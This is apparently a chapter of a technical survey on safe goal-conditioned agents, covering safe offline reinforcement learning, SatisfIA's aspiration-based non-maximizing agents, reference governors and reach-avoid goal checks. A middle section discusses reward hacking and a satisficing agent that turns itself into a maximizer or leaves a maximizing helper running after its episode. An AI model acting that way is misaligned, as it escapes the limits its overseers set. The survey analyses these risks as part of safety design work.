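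They also give a theoretical reason to expect outcomes to vary smoothly with targets. In a nearly deterministic environment, the gap between targets and outcomes consists mainly of a smooth random function, which a Gaussian process can describe, and a small bias. The random part shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes, so four times as many episodes would halve it. This result holds only for target pairs that the data cover, but PLS doesn't depend on the gap being small because it measures what the policy does.

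PLS was the only one of seven methods that kept average safety cost within the limit on all nine tasks, whether the limit was 20 or 40. With the limit at 20, it reduced the cost on Ant-Circle from 44.6 to 15.4, while the return fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is the best return in the data. On Hopper-Velocity, it raised the return from 0.68 to 0.83 and the cost from 2.4 to 8.4, while staying under the limit. The comparison favours PLS because it could run extra episodes in the environment, while Constrained Decision Transformer kept its first pair of targets. But both used the same underlying policies, so the gains came from choosing better targets.

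### What coverage guarantees

Without such a search, the accuracy of a request depends heavily on how often the data contain it. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for an ideal Constrained Decision Transformer, with unlimited data and a network that can represent the recorded behaviour exactly. For both return and cost, averaged over starting states,

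target − actual ≤ C ε (1/α + 2) H².

Here H is the number of steps and C is a constant. The coverage α is the minimum probability, from every starting state, that the recorded behaviour produces exactly the requested pair. The environment must also be nearly deterministic, meaning that at each step the reward, cost and next state depart from a fixed rule with probability at most ε. This largely excludes the lucky gambles of the previous chapter. Finally, each step's reward and cost must be subtracted from their respective targets.

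With C set to 1 and episodes of 200 steps, the bound depends heavily on coverage. If ε is one in a million and a tenth of the recorded episodes match the request, the bound is 0.48. If only one in a thousand match, it is about 40. With ε at one in a thousand, even the well-covered request has a bound of 480, which is useless if no step can earn more than 1, because an episode can then earn at most 200. The theorem is more useful for identifying what makes requests unreliable than for estimating the error in a long, noisy task.

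Coverage requires the reward and safety-cost targets to occur together in the data. In the delivery example, many recorded days may have had 70 parcels and many may have had 10 near misses, but if no day had both, α is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee for infeasible requests, but clipping a request to a pair that occurs often can bring it back within the theorem's scope.

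The published inequality also limits the error in only one direction. It limits how far the agent's return and cost can fall below their targets, but safety requires a limit on how far the cost can rise above its target. The argument in the proof appears to work in both directions, and Wachi and colleagues had already proved a two-sided bound that also worsens as coverage falls. Their bound uses probability densities, so it can handle returns and costs that vary continuously, where any exact pair has probability zero.

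### Training for safer trade-offs

Bai and colleagues respond to poor coverage by changing the training and leaving the request as it is. Their method, RCDT, gives each recorded episode with return R and cost K the weight

exp(aR) × sigmoid(b(c − K)),

where a and b are positive settings and c is a reference cost. The first factor favours high returns. The second is close to 1 for episodes far below the reference cost, one half at that cost and close to 0 far above it. RCDT also learns to estimate the long-term reward and cost of actions. It favours actions with higher estimated reward and penalizes those with higher estimated cost, strengthening the penalty whenever the average estimate is above a reference level. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds learned reward and cost values to a policy of this kind.

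Bai and colleagues compared RCDT with Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) on 34 simulated robot and driving tasks, averaging each task's results over three cost limits. The table shows costs as multiples of the limit, so any value above 1 exceeds it.

| Task group | Return, CDT | Return, RCDT | Cost, CDT | Cost, RCDT | Tasks over the limit, CDT | Tasks over the limit, RCDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
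| SafetyGym (17) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 8 | 4 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 2 | 0 |

RCDT improved both averages in every group, most of all in MetaDrive's driving tasks. But its cost still exceeded the limit on five tasks, reaching 2.46 times the limit on one where a simulated car drives in circles. TraC, a rival method that trains a separate policy for each limit, exceeded the limit on four tasks but had lower average returns in every group. Averaging over limits can also hide violations. A policy with costs of 1.8 times the strictest limit and 0.6 and 0.3 times the other two would average 0.9 and count as safe.

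Bai and colleagues removed parts of the method on three tasks to see what each part contributed. In a swimming task, removing the cost penalty raised the cost from 0.46 to 0.82 times the limit and left the return unchanged at 0.68.

They also tested thinner data coverage by deleting the 40 per cent of episodes with the highest returns. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, Constrained Decision Transformer's safety cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64 times the limit, while RCDT's rose from 0.08 to 0.75. In the swimming task, however, RCDT's return fell from 0.68 to 0.43, while Constrained Decision Transformer's stayed at 0.63. Both methods kept within the cost limit in that task.

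## Keeping an aspiration feasible at every step

Return-conditioned policies can miss their targets because they learn from recorded behaviour what to do for each one. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues instead use a model of the environment to calculate which totals the agent can still reach. Their agent has an aspiration, a value or set of values that its expected total should equal or fall within. If the model is right and the first aspiration is feasible, every later aspiration is also feasible and the agent meets the original one on average.

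### Reasons for not maximizing

Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a largely volunteer research project on agents of this kind. Its case against maximizing is based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. One result is reward hacking. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023), an internship report that Heitzig supervised, gives the example of a boat-racing agent that circled to collect bonuses instead of racing.

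SatisfIA proposes giving powerful systems acceptable ranges of outcomes to aim for. A climate-managing system might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. Many policies can meet such a range, so the agent can pick a cautious one. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, add that many tasks involve several quantities that nobody knows how to combine into a single reward.

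A range can still leave out something important, just as a lower parcel target can. The climate system could keep both temperature and GDP within bounds while ruining rainfall over farmland.

### Clipping a single number

Suppose the agent has two actions, with expected totals of 2 and 10. These are the ends of the state's feasible interval. The agent clips the requested aspiration to this interval and then calculates how far up the interval the result lies, as a fraction λ:

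λ = (clipped aspiration − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The relative aspiration λ is 0 for an agent that minimizes and 1 for an agent that maximizes. If an agent has two actions, worth 2 and 10, and an aspiration of 6, then λ is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, so it takes each action half the time and averages 6. If it also had actions worth 5 and 7, Dumas's rule would mix those two instead, because it uses the nearest values on either side of the aspiration.

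If the user asks for 14, the clip lowers the aspiration to 10. λ is then 1, so the agent always takes the action worth 10, as a maximizer would. A request below 2 produces a minimizer, which can be just as extreme.

Clipping ensures that the agent can meet the aspiration it receives, but a user who asks for too much still gets the kind of agent the design was meant to avoid. A safety case that relies on aspirations therefore has to show that requests will stay well inside the feasible interval, and users generally don't know where it ends.

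Narrower bounds would help, and Dumas suggests clipping to the values of two more moderate policies, such as those with λ at 0.2 and 0.8. In the example, the permitted interval would run from 3.6 to 8.4, so a request for 14 would become 8.4. The agent would give up some achievable totals to stay away from both ends of the achievable range.

It is unclear how much this improves safety. Dumas points out that an agent with λ below 1 may still be close enough to maximizing to exploit its reward. The effects of a fixed λ are also hard to predict over several steps. In one of Dumas's examples, the best possible total is 20, but reaching it takes two choices in a row. An agent that applies the same λ to both choices averages 20λ², so at λ = 0.5 it averages 5, a quarter of the maximum. To obtain a particular total, the agent has to adjust λ as it goes.

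### From state to action to next state

Dumas shows that subtracting each reward from the aspiration, as return-conditioned policies do, can fail even when the agent knows all the rewards. In the example, an agent with an aspiration of 10 takes an action that brings either 15 or 1, with equal probability. After receiving 1, its new aspiration is 9, which it collects for a total of 10. After receiving 15, its new aspiration is −5, which it can't reach, so its total stays at 15. The average total is therefore 12.5 instead of 10.

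Heitzig's group rescales the aspiration instead. Suppose the agent is equally likely to receive 1 or 15. After receiving 1, it can collect anything from 0 to 9 more, and after receiving 15 it can collect nothing more. The action's expected total therefore ranges from (15 + 1)/2 = 8 to (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5. An aspiration of 10 lies 4/9 of the way up this interval, and the agent uses the same fraction at the next step. After receiving 1, it aims for 4/9 of 9, which is 4, and finishes with 5. The two possible totals are then 5 and 15, which average 10.

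The full procedure for a single number works like this:

1. Working backwards from the end of the episode, calculate the lowest and highest expected total from every state, and from every action in every state.
2. Clip the current aspiration to each action's interval. The result is that action's own aspiration.
3. Choose one action whose aspiration is at or below the state's and one whose aspiration is at or above it. Draw between them with the probability that makes the average equal to the state's aspiration.
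4. Take the action, and note how far up the action's interval its aspiration was, as a fraction λ.
5. In the new state, set the aspiration at the same fraction of that state's interval, and return to step 2.

Step 3 always has candidates. Some action has the same highest total as the state, so clipping a feasible aspiration to that action's interval can't lower it. Likewise, clipping to the interval of the action with the lowest total can't raise it. The result of step 5 stays in the feasible interval because λ is always between 0 and 1.

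To see that the average comes out right, note that each end of an action's interval is itself an average:

lowest(action) = average of [reward + lowest(next state)],

and similarly for the highest. Here "reward" is only the change in the measured quantity, and more of it need not be better. If the agent moves the same fraction λ up the interval in every possible next state, the average of reward plus new aspiration moves the same fraction up the action's interval, which is where the action's aspiration was. At the end of the episode nothing remains to collect, and the aspiration is zero. Reasoning backwards from there, the agent meets every earlier aspiration on average, including the first.

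Step 2 can make the agent maximize even when its aspiration is modest. Suppose the delivery robot has an aspiration of 45 parcels, and the side streets allow 0 to 40 parcels, the mixed route 10 to 55 and the main road 50 to 70. If the robot chooses at random between the side streets and the main road, the clipped aspirations are 40 and 50, and equal chances give an average of 45. But 40 is the top of the first interval and 50 is the bottom of the other, so the robot has to deliver as many parcels as it can on the side streets and as few as it can on the main road. The mixed route allows 45 without either extreme. The guarantee holds for both choices, so whether the agent stays moderate depends on how it picks its candidates in step 3.

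### Several quantities at once

Dima and colleagues extend the method to any number of quantities. The aspiration becomes a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Their example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The quantities can also be probabilities, so a user could require at least a 95 per cent chance of one event and at most a 1 per cent chance of another, provided that some policy achieves both.

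The feasible set is convex too, because the agent can randomize between policies. For the three delivery routes in the previous chapter, the set is a triangle with corners at 40 parcels with 2 near misses, 55 with 10, and 70 with 20. Taking the mixed route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time gives an average of 55 parcels and 10.5 near misses.

Real feasible sets can have a vast number of corners. Ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 deterministic policies, and any of them might produce a corner. Dima and colleagues therefore pick only d + 1 reference policies, where d is the number of quantities, and work inside the simplex that the policies' expected totals span. The simplex is an interval for one quantity, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Mixing the reference policies can achieve any total inside it. Some achievable totals lie outside it,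 so a badly placed simplex would cause false blocks. The algorithm places the simplex around a point that is both feasible and acceptable to the user, and a suitable set of reference policies always exists.

The method cannot start if the aspiration set lies entirely outside the feasible set. The scalar version clips an excessive request to the nearest feasible number, but the paper has no equivalent for sets.

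Each action has its own simplex, into which the agent has to fit its aspiration set. The agent shifts a copy of the set towards the simplex and, if the copy is too big, shrinks it until it fits. Shrinking preserves the guarantee because every point of the smaller set was already acceptable. It gives the agent more freedom in the current step but less choice later on.

The agent then draws its action from d + 2 candidates. It can select the first candidate by any rule. Each of the others pulls towards a different corner of the state's simplex, so together they can compensate for the first one's effect. The agent uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the probabilities that make the first action as likely as possible while keeping the average inside the aspiration set. After acting, the agent shifts and shrinks the set again to fit the new state's simplex.

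Choosing each action takes fairly little computation. When the aspiration is a simplex, the time required grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times d⁴, where d is the number of quantities, so going from two quantities to four multiplies the bound by 16. Dima and colleagues could not prove a limit on the number of attempts needed to find the reference policies, but tests on randomly generated environments suggested that the number grows in proportion to d. If the policies' totals lay in random directions around the chosen point, the expected number would be 2d + 1, or five attempts for two quantities.

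The guarantee requires a known model with finitely many states, none of which can recur within an episode. A designer can ensure the last condition by including the time in the state, but this requires a separate copy of every state for each time step. Preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. That is manageable in a small simulated world, but a realistic one has an enormous number of combinations, and nobody knows the transition probabilities exactly.

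### Using the freedom for safety

The first candidate action can be any action, so Dima and colleagues propose several criteria for choosing it. One favours actions that keep the total from varying much. Another penalizes departures from a default policy, which could come from observing people do similar tasks.

A third penalizes "disordering potential", which is how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried, or if it malfunctioned, as measured by entropy. For a last choice among n actions whose results are certain, the formula gives ln n, about 2.08 for eight actions and 0.69 for two. The published recursion has a small flaw, because it also counts randomness in the actions. Adding a second button that does the same thing as the first would raise the score without making the environment any less predictable.

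The paper advises against minimizing these scores, because that would be another form of extreme optimization. It favors choosing actions at random, with low-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. The paper does not test whether any of the criteria makes an agent safer.

### When the agent has to learn the intervals

Dumas had earlier tried an approach that didn't need a known model. It used deep Q-learning, in which a network learns from experience to predict the value of each action. Dumas tested it in three small environments. In the first, the agent repeatedly chose between options with noisy rewards. In the second, a boat moved around a grid, gaining 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and losing 1 for any other move. In the third, the agent had to reach the far corner of an empty room, with a reward only at the end. Dumas scaled returns so that a maximizer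 would get 1, trained every agent ten times and evaluated each run over 100 episodes.

Across fixed values of λ, average return rose linearly in the first environment. In the boat race the relationship looked quadratic, so half the relative aspiration would bring roughly a quarter of the maximum return. The curve for the empty room was similar but noisier, and it dropped at λ = 1 because the learning algorithm was unstable there.

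Dumas then compared rescaling, plain subtraction and blends of the two by measuring the gap between requested and average returns for ten aspirations. Agents came close to their targets only when they relied mostly on subtraction, which, unlike rescaling, has no guarantee.

Rescaling, like the cost limits in the previous chapter, needs accurate values and not just a correct ranking. Suppose two actions have true values of 2 and 10, but the network has so far learned 1 and 5. A maximizer still picks the right action. An agent with an aspiration of 4 calculates λ as (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 and gets 8 on average, twice what the user wanted. If the user instead asks for 6, the middle of the true range, the agent clips the aspiration to 5 because it underestimates what is feasible. It then takes the better action every time and averages 10, just as a maximizer would.

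Something close to this happened in the experiments. The agent's initial estimates of what it could achieve were too low, and it often settled into a poor strategy as it explored less. Subtraction is less sensitive to such errors because it uses the rewards the agent actually receives. An agent that has overshot can detect this and stop collecting rewards, if the environment allows it.

Rescaling also required three sets of value estimates that depended on each other and on the policy. A later variant trained the upper and lower bounds separately. After 100,000 steps, its policies had stopped changing but its values were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling performed as well as subtraction in the first two environments but still did badly in the empty room. Dumas suspected that the two bounding policies had learned from different parts of the room, but had not tested this. He concluded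 that the method was too unstable to replace ordinary maximizing agents.

Dima and colleagues are more hopeful, citing preliminary experiments with a single quantity, but they give no figures. Little further work seems to have followed. They published a slightly corrected version of their paper in February 2025, and the project's series of posts, which Heitzig (2024) introduced in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, still had only its original five instalments in November 2025.

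### Would the agent turn itself into a maximizer?

Satisficing is an older idea for avoiding maximization, in which the agent looks for an outcome that is at least good enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that this offers little protection if the agent can modify itself. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so replacing the satisficer with a maximizer does at least as well by the satisficer's own standard. If reaching the threshold directly is complicated and self-modification is easy, becoming a maximizer is the simpler solution.

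A commenter on the post gave an example in which becoming a maximizer is the only solution. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, it can take 9 or refuse and get 10. The satisficer can predict that it would accept the 9, so its expected total is 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and have an expected total of 9, so the satisficer has to become a maximizer before the toss to meet its threshold.

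SatisfIA answers that its agents don't regard more as better. An agent that aims for exactly 8.75 in this game has no reason to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would average 9 and miss the target. Under the rescaling procedure, 8.75 is halfway up the feasible interval from 8.5 to 9, so after winning the toss the agent takes 9 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that aims for 9 is at the top of the interval and refuses the first prize, just as Armstrong's maximizer would. The reply therefore works only for aspirations inside the interval, and it fails when an excessive request is clipped to the top.

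This protection doesn't extend to instructions of the form "at least 9", since maximizing also satisfies them. Dima and colleagues note that their algorithm may narrow such an aspiration during the episode, making the agent maximize less often than an ordinary satisficer, but the agent starts out as one.

Even inside the interval, an exact target removes the agent's reason to prefer a maximizer but doesn't stop it from starting one. Suppose the world model includes one action that starts a maximizing program and is certain to bring a total of 10, and another that brings 2. An agent with an aspiration of 6 could choose between them by tossing a coin. Its average would be exactly 6, but it would start the maximizer half the time. The guarantee allows this, and the first candidate action may be anything, so the safety criteria have to prevent it. A penalty for departing from human behaviour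 would probably discourage such an action if the default policy never does anything like it.

Another commenter proposed instead rewarding the agent only when the total ends up in an acceptable range, with a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. Armstrong replied that such an agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. If the range applies to the actual count, the agent may put great effort into becoming slightly more certain of it, for example by obsessively counting the paperclips it already has, as Armstrong's post mentions. An aspiration about the average avoids that incentive because extra certainty gains the agent nothing, but it tolerates gambles like the coin toss above.

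Commenters also raised the possibility that a satisficer might build a maximizing helper and leave it running after reaching its own goal. An exact target gives some protection against this if the helper's output counts towards the total. But the total covers only the current episode, so the agent could still fulfill its aspiration if the helper became active after the episode ended.

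## Replacing an unsafe goal with the nearest safe one

An aspiration covers a whole episode, but most machines also receive more immediate goals, such as a speed, a position or an object to pick up. Control engineers have clipped these goals since at least the mid-1990s with reference governors, which use a model of the system to predict whether a goal is safe. Later systems replace the model with learned estimates. Some also handle goals such as objects on a table, for which the nearest substitute is less obvious.

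### The reference governor

A reference governor passes on safe commands unchanged and alters the others. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (Garone and Nicotra, 2014) presents it as an option for engineers who want to keep a controller that works well near its target but may break constraints during large changes.

The classical rule moves the command as far towards the request as the constraints allow:

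new command = old command + κ × (requested command − old command),

where κ is the largest number from 0 to 1 for which the predicted behaviour satisfies every constraint. Suppose the old command is 2, the user requests 10, and any command above 6 would break a constraint. The full change would be 8, but only half of it is safe, so κ = 0.5 and the new command is 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.

The scalar clip from the first chapter would also give 6. The two methods differ when the system overshoots. Suppose a crane's load swings past each new position by a quarter of the distance moved, and there is a wall at 6. Clipping the command to 6 would swing the load toward 7 and into the wall. A governor predicts what will happen if it holds a candidate command constant from now on. A command of 5.2 swings the load to exactly 6, so the governor chooses 5.2, with κ = 0.4. It repeats the calculation at every time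 step. Once the load has settled at 5.2, the governor can raise the command to 5.84, and the command gradually approaches 6.

When a command consists of several numbers, the classical governor searches only along the straight line from the old command to the request. Suppose a drone at the origin receives a request to fly to a point 10 metres east and 10 metres north, but a fence stands 2 metres to the east. The governor stops at 2 metres east and 2 metres north. Projection would pick the point 2 metres east and 10 metres north, which is closer to the request. Searching along a line is simpler, but the result can be further from the request than safety requires.

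Garone and Nicotra's version uses a Lyapunov function instead of simulating the future. This function measures how far the system is from settling, and it cannot rise while the command stays constant. For each command, the designer calculates a level of the function below which the system cannot break a constraint. In its simplest form, the governor moves the command at a speed proportional to the gap between that level and the function's current value. The command slows as the gap closes and speeds up again as the system settles. If the request stays constant, the command converges to it, or to the best safe approximation along the line if the request is unsafe.

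### Holding the old command

If no change is safe, the governor sets κ to 0 and keeps the old command. This is normally safe. The governor accepted the old command because the system's predicted behaviour under it satisfied the constraints at every future moment. One step later, the system is further along the same path, the rest of which is still safe.

This argument holds only if the prediction is right. Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications*, prove that holding the command also works when unmeasured disturbances affect the system, as long as they stay within known bounds. The larger the disturbances a governor has to allow for, the fewer commands it can accept, until it can accept none. When disturbances change slowly, their controller estimates and cancels them, so the governor has to allow only for the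 estimation error. Their examples include an aircraft with ice on its wings.

The fallback of keeping the old command can fail if the model changes. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) combines a governor with a controller that keeps re-estimating its model from measurements. Suppose the old command is 6 and the request is 10, but the latest model predicts that only commands up to 4 are safe. Every value of κ from 0 to 1 gives a command between 6 and 10, so the classical rule cannot find one that the model predicts is safe.

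Oveissi and Goel's governor therefore drops κ and searches a whole range of commands. It tries 21 evenly spaced candidates, then searches twice more on a finer scale around the best one. If any candidates pass, it picks the one closest to the request. In the example it would move back from 6 to 4. If none pass, it picks the command with the smallest

predicted violation + 0.001 × (command − request)²,

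where the violation is the sum of the squared amounts by which the constrained quantities exceed their limits over the next 200 steps. The small second term mainly decides between commands with similar violations.

The governor kept the constrained quantity within its limit in three simulations, although in two of them there were periods when no candidate passed. In the hardest simulation, the system had 100 state variables, and the governor used a model with only seven. Oveissi and Goel prove no guarantees for their method and describe the work as a preliminary numerical investigation. The result is mainly useful as a warning about systems that learn while they operate, because a goal that passes before an update may fail after it.

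### Learning how far a command can move

A governor can also learn without building a full model. *Safe Learning Reference Governor* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes one that satisfies its constraints even while it is learning. It compares d, the distance from the output's settled value under the current command to the nearest constraint boundary, with D, the furthest the output would stray from that value after a proposed change in the command. If D is no larger than d, the change is safe because the output can't cross the boundary.

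The designer can measure d in advance by testing constant commands, but D is unknown, so the governor relies on a known limit, L, on how quickly D can grow. Suppose a truck in a steady turn leans by 3 degrees and must not lean by more than 5, so d is 2. If each extra degree of steering can add at most 2 degrees to D, the governor can safely allow 1 degree of steering. Suppose it does, and the lean deviates by only 1.2 degrees. A change of x degrees can then cause a deviation of at most 1.2 + 2(x − 1), so the governor can now allow x = 1.4 in the same situation. Each measurement can allow a larger change without first testing one that might be unsafe.

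The guarantee holds only if the estimate of L is not too low. An estimate that is too high keeps the governor safe but slows its learning. The guarantee also requires the system to settle under every constant command. A related version stored what the governor had learned in a neural network. Liu and colleagues point out that the strict guarantee may then no longer hold, because the network only approximates what was learned.

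Liu and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated fuel truck. Such trucks often drive with partly filled tanks, and the sloshing fuel makes them prone to roll over. A learning governor was attractive because no accurate model of sloshing ran fast enough for use on the road. The simulation represented the fuel as a moving pendulum, but the governor didn't have access to that model. It adjusted the steering command as little as it could while preventing rollover. The tests included sudden steering changes, changes in driving conditions, and a standard manoeuvre that swings the wheel from side to side with a pause. They report that the governor protected the truck effectively, but a simulation can't show how well the estimate of L would hold for a real truck.

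### Treating the goal as part of the state

Governors don't work well with many learned policies, which may never settle or may steer into a wall on the way to a reasonable position. Jeong and Bajcsy's system, SALT ("safe alternatives"), therefore tests each goal against the robot's own policy before the robot moves.

The check uses two numbers for each state. The target margin l is positive until the robot reaches its goal and zero or negative once it has. The failure margin h is positive if the robot is failing, for example by touching a wall, and otherwise zero or negative. SALT combines them into a reach-avoid value:

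V(s, g) = max{ h(s), min{ l(s), V(s′, g) } },

where s′ is the state that follows s under the robot's own policy. A goal passes if its value is zero or less.

The inner part of the formula has a low value if the robot is at the goal now or will safely get there later. The outer part overrides this if the robot is failing now. The table applies the formula to an invented three-step drive, working backwards from the last step.

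| Step | l | h | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

At the last step, the value is the larger of l and h, which is −0.3. At step 2, it is max{−0.2, min{0.8, −0.3}} = −0.2, and the value at step 1 is also −0.2. The goal passes, and −0.2 measures how close the vehicle came to the wall. If the vehicle had hit the wall at step 2, with an h of 0.1, the value at step 1 would have been 0.1, and the goal would have failed even though the vehicle reached it afterwards. But a crash after arrival doesn't affect the value, so a goal can pass even if the vehicle can't safely stay there.

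Jeong and Bajcsy cover every goal with one network by treating the goal as an extra state variable that never changes. In their driving task, the physical state consists of two coordinates and a heading, and the goal is a position along the far end of a corridor. The network learns a value for every combination of these four numbers. This is more work than learning the value for a single goal, but it happens before the robot is put into use. After that, checking a new goal takes only one evaluation of the network.

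The formula in its pure form doesn't guarantee that repeated updates will converge, so SALT trains on a discounted version:

V(s, g) = γ max{ h(s), min{ l(s), V(s′, g) } } + (1 − γ) max{ l(s), h(s) }.

The last term is the value if the episode ended immediately. It is never lower than the main term, so discounting can only raise the value and make the test stricter. In the three-step example, a γ of 0.9 would raise the value at step 1 from −0.2 to 0.11, causing a false block. Training therefore increases γ from 0.9 to 0.9999, which brings the value at step 1 back to almost exactly −0.2. An exact solution would never produce a false pass, but the network only approximates it and can produce both false passes and false blocks.

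### Searching for a goal that passes

If the requested goal fails, SALT looks for the goal with the smallest distance from it among those whose value is zero or less. With a handful of objects on a table, it can check every one. Positions are continuous, so it searches at random:

1. Draw 100 candidate goals from a normal distribution centred on the request, with a variance of 0.1.
2. Discard the candidates with a positive value.
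3. If any remain, propose the one closest to the request.
4. If none remain, double the variance and draw again.

With distances in metres, the first candidates typically lie about 30 centimetres from the request. Seven doublings increase that spread to about 3.6 metres, so the search eventually covers the whole end of the corridor. Jeong and Bajcsy found that the search rarely had to widen. Each extra candidate adds to the risk that the network classifies an unsafe goal as safe, a problem covered in a later chapter.

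Unlike the classical governor's straight-line method, the search can find safe goals on the other side of an unsafe stretch. But it has no old command to fall back on, because at the start of a task the robot isn't already pursuing a goal safely. If the search finds nothing, the robot can only stay put and ask the user for another goal.

### How often the value is wrong

Jeong and Bajcsy compared the network's predictions with what the policy did. For driving, they checked a grid of a million combinations of position, heading and goal. For manipulation, a simulated robot arm had to lift a red mug, a red bowl or a brown bowl. This task had about 20 state variables, too many for a full grid, so they ran ten batches of 1,000 random cases.

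| Prediction and outcome | Driving | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the robot succeeded | 55.51% | 59.98% |
| Passed, but the robot failed (false pass) | 1.28% | 12.64% |
| Blocked, and the robot would have failed | 39.48% | 14.55% |
| Blocked, but the robot would have succeeded (false block) | 3.72% | 12.83% |

The network worked well in driving, where it caught 97 per cent of the goals that would have failed, and only about 2 per cent of the goals it approved led to failure. In manipulation, it missed nearly half of the goals that would have failed, and 17 per cent of the goals it approved led to failure. Its manipulation predictions were right in about 75 per cent of cases, but approving every goal would have been right in 73 per cent.

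Jeong and Bajcsy deliberately sampled the manipulation cases near the network's decision boundary, where values are close to zero and mistakes are most likely. The resulting figures therefore don't measure the error rate in ordinary use, where most requests may be easier. But a search for the nearest acceptable goal tends to end close to that boundary, at least when goals are continuous, so accuracy there matters more than it would for a test that only approved or rejected requests.

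They also compared SALT with two other ways of predicting failure. The first, Ensemble, trains five copies of the policy and stops the robot when their proposed next actions differ too much. The second, RewardSum, learns an ordinary value function, which adds up discounted rewards. In such a sum, progress towards the goal can offset a collision, whereas the reach-avoid value keeps the worst moment before arrival. The table shows the results for 1,000 random cases, repeated ten times.

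| Method | Driving: false passes | Driving: false blocks | Manipulation: false passes | Manipulation: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 19.80% | 12.31% | 5.26% | 32.65% |
| RewardSum | 35.78% | 4.87% | 22.01% | 8.85% |
| SALT | 4.38% | 1.28% | 12.33% | 13.23% |

SALT made the fewest errors overall in both tasks, but in manipulation Ensemble had fewer than half as many false passes as SALT, because it stopped the robot in about 60 per cent of cases. Jeong and Bajcsy call Ensemble overly pessimistic, which is fair if an unnecessary request for help is as bad as a dropped bowl. If the arm were handling something dangerous, Ensemble might be the better choice.

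The driving figures need some caution because SALT has more false blocks than false passes in the first table but fewer in the second. The total error is similar, at 5.0 and 5.7 per cent, so the false-pass rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. Ensemble's driving cases also contained only about half as many actual failures as those of the other two methods, so its results aren't fully comparable with theirs.

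### A running robot that changes its own velocity

SALT checks a goal once, before the robot starts. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a reach-avoid value continuously on a four-legged robot that runs at up to 3.1 metres per second. The system has two policies. The agile policy runs the robot to a requested position and has learned to avoid obstacles, though not reliably. The recovery policy only follows velocity commands.

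The value network estimates whether the agile policy will reach the position without a collision. Its inputs are the robot's velocity, the position of the goal and the distances to obstacles in 11 directions. As long as the value stays below −0.05, the agile policy is in control. The threshold is slightly below zero to allow for errors in the network. If the value rises to −0.05 or more, the system chooses a new velocity:

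minimize the predicted distance to the goal, subject to V(velocity, goal, obstacles) < −0.05.

The system predicts the distance for 0.05 seconds ahead. To test a candidate velocity, it gives the network that velocity in place of the real one. A passing value means that the agile policy would be safe if the robot were already moving at that velocity. The recovery policy then tries to reach the chosen velocity as fast as possible, and the agile policy takes over again when the value has fallen. The destination stays the same because the system clips only the intermediate goal that the recovery policy receives. It can find a suitable velocity within five calculation steps.

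He and colleagues tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres, over 10,000 random episodes for each of three training runs.

| | Agile policy alone | With value network and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Collided | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| Ran out of time | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| Average speed when successful | 2.39 m/s | 2.08 m/s |

The system prevented about three quarters of the collisions, reducing them by 16 percentage points, but timeouts rose by 14 points and few of the episodes it saved from collision became successes. He and colleagues attribute the timeouts to dense groups of obstacles, where the robot gets stuck because every safe move leads away from the goal. Choosing the nearest acceptable command at each moment has this weakness in general, since it can miss a long, safe route to the goal that starts by leading away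 from it.

The exact threshold made little difference, with values between −0.001 and −0.1 giving collision rates between 4.3 and 5.8 per cent. The definition of failure in the training data mattered more. At first, h jumped from −1 to 1 at the moment of collision, and the network failed to detect danger at the sides of obstacles. He and colleagues then raised h gradually over the last ten time steps before each collision. Without this change, the robot collided in 14.7 per cent of episodes, almost as often as some versions of the agile policy did on their own.

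On a real robot, the system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three test sites. Its only collision in a dim corridor happened because the camera system failed to detect an object, which no check on velocities could have corrected. The value network had trained only with stationary obstacles. It coped with people and pushchairs by reassessing the situation as they moved, but He and colleagues warn that an obstacle may still hit the robot if it moves faster than the recovery policy can move the robot.

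### What counts as near

The distance measure determines which of the goals allowed by the constraint the user gets. Distance in metres is a sensible measure for the running robot, but it works less well for choosing a substitute object. A bowl may be right next to the mug that a user asked for and still be useless for drinking coffee, while a suitable cup is at the far end of the table.

In the March 2025 revision of their paper, Jeong and Bajcsy compare three measures based on meaning. One uses a language model to convert descriptions of the objects into lists of numbers, then compares the lists. Another asks GPT-4o which object is most closely related to the requested one, given what the user intends to do. The third, called SIRL, repeatedly shows a user three objects, asks which two are most alike, and learns from the answers which features matter to that person.

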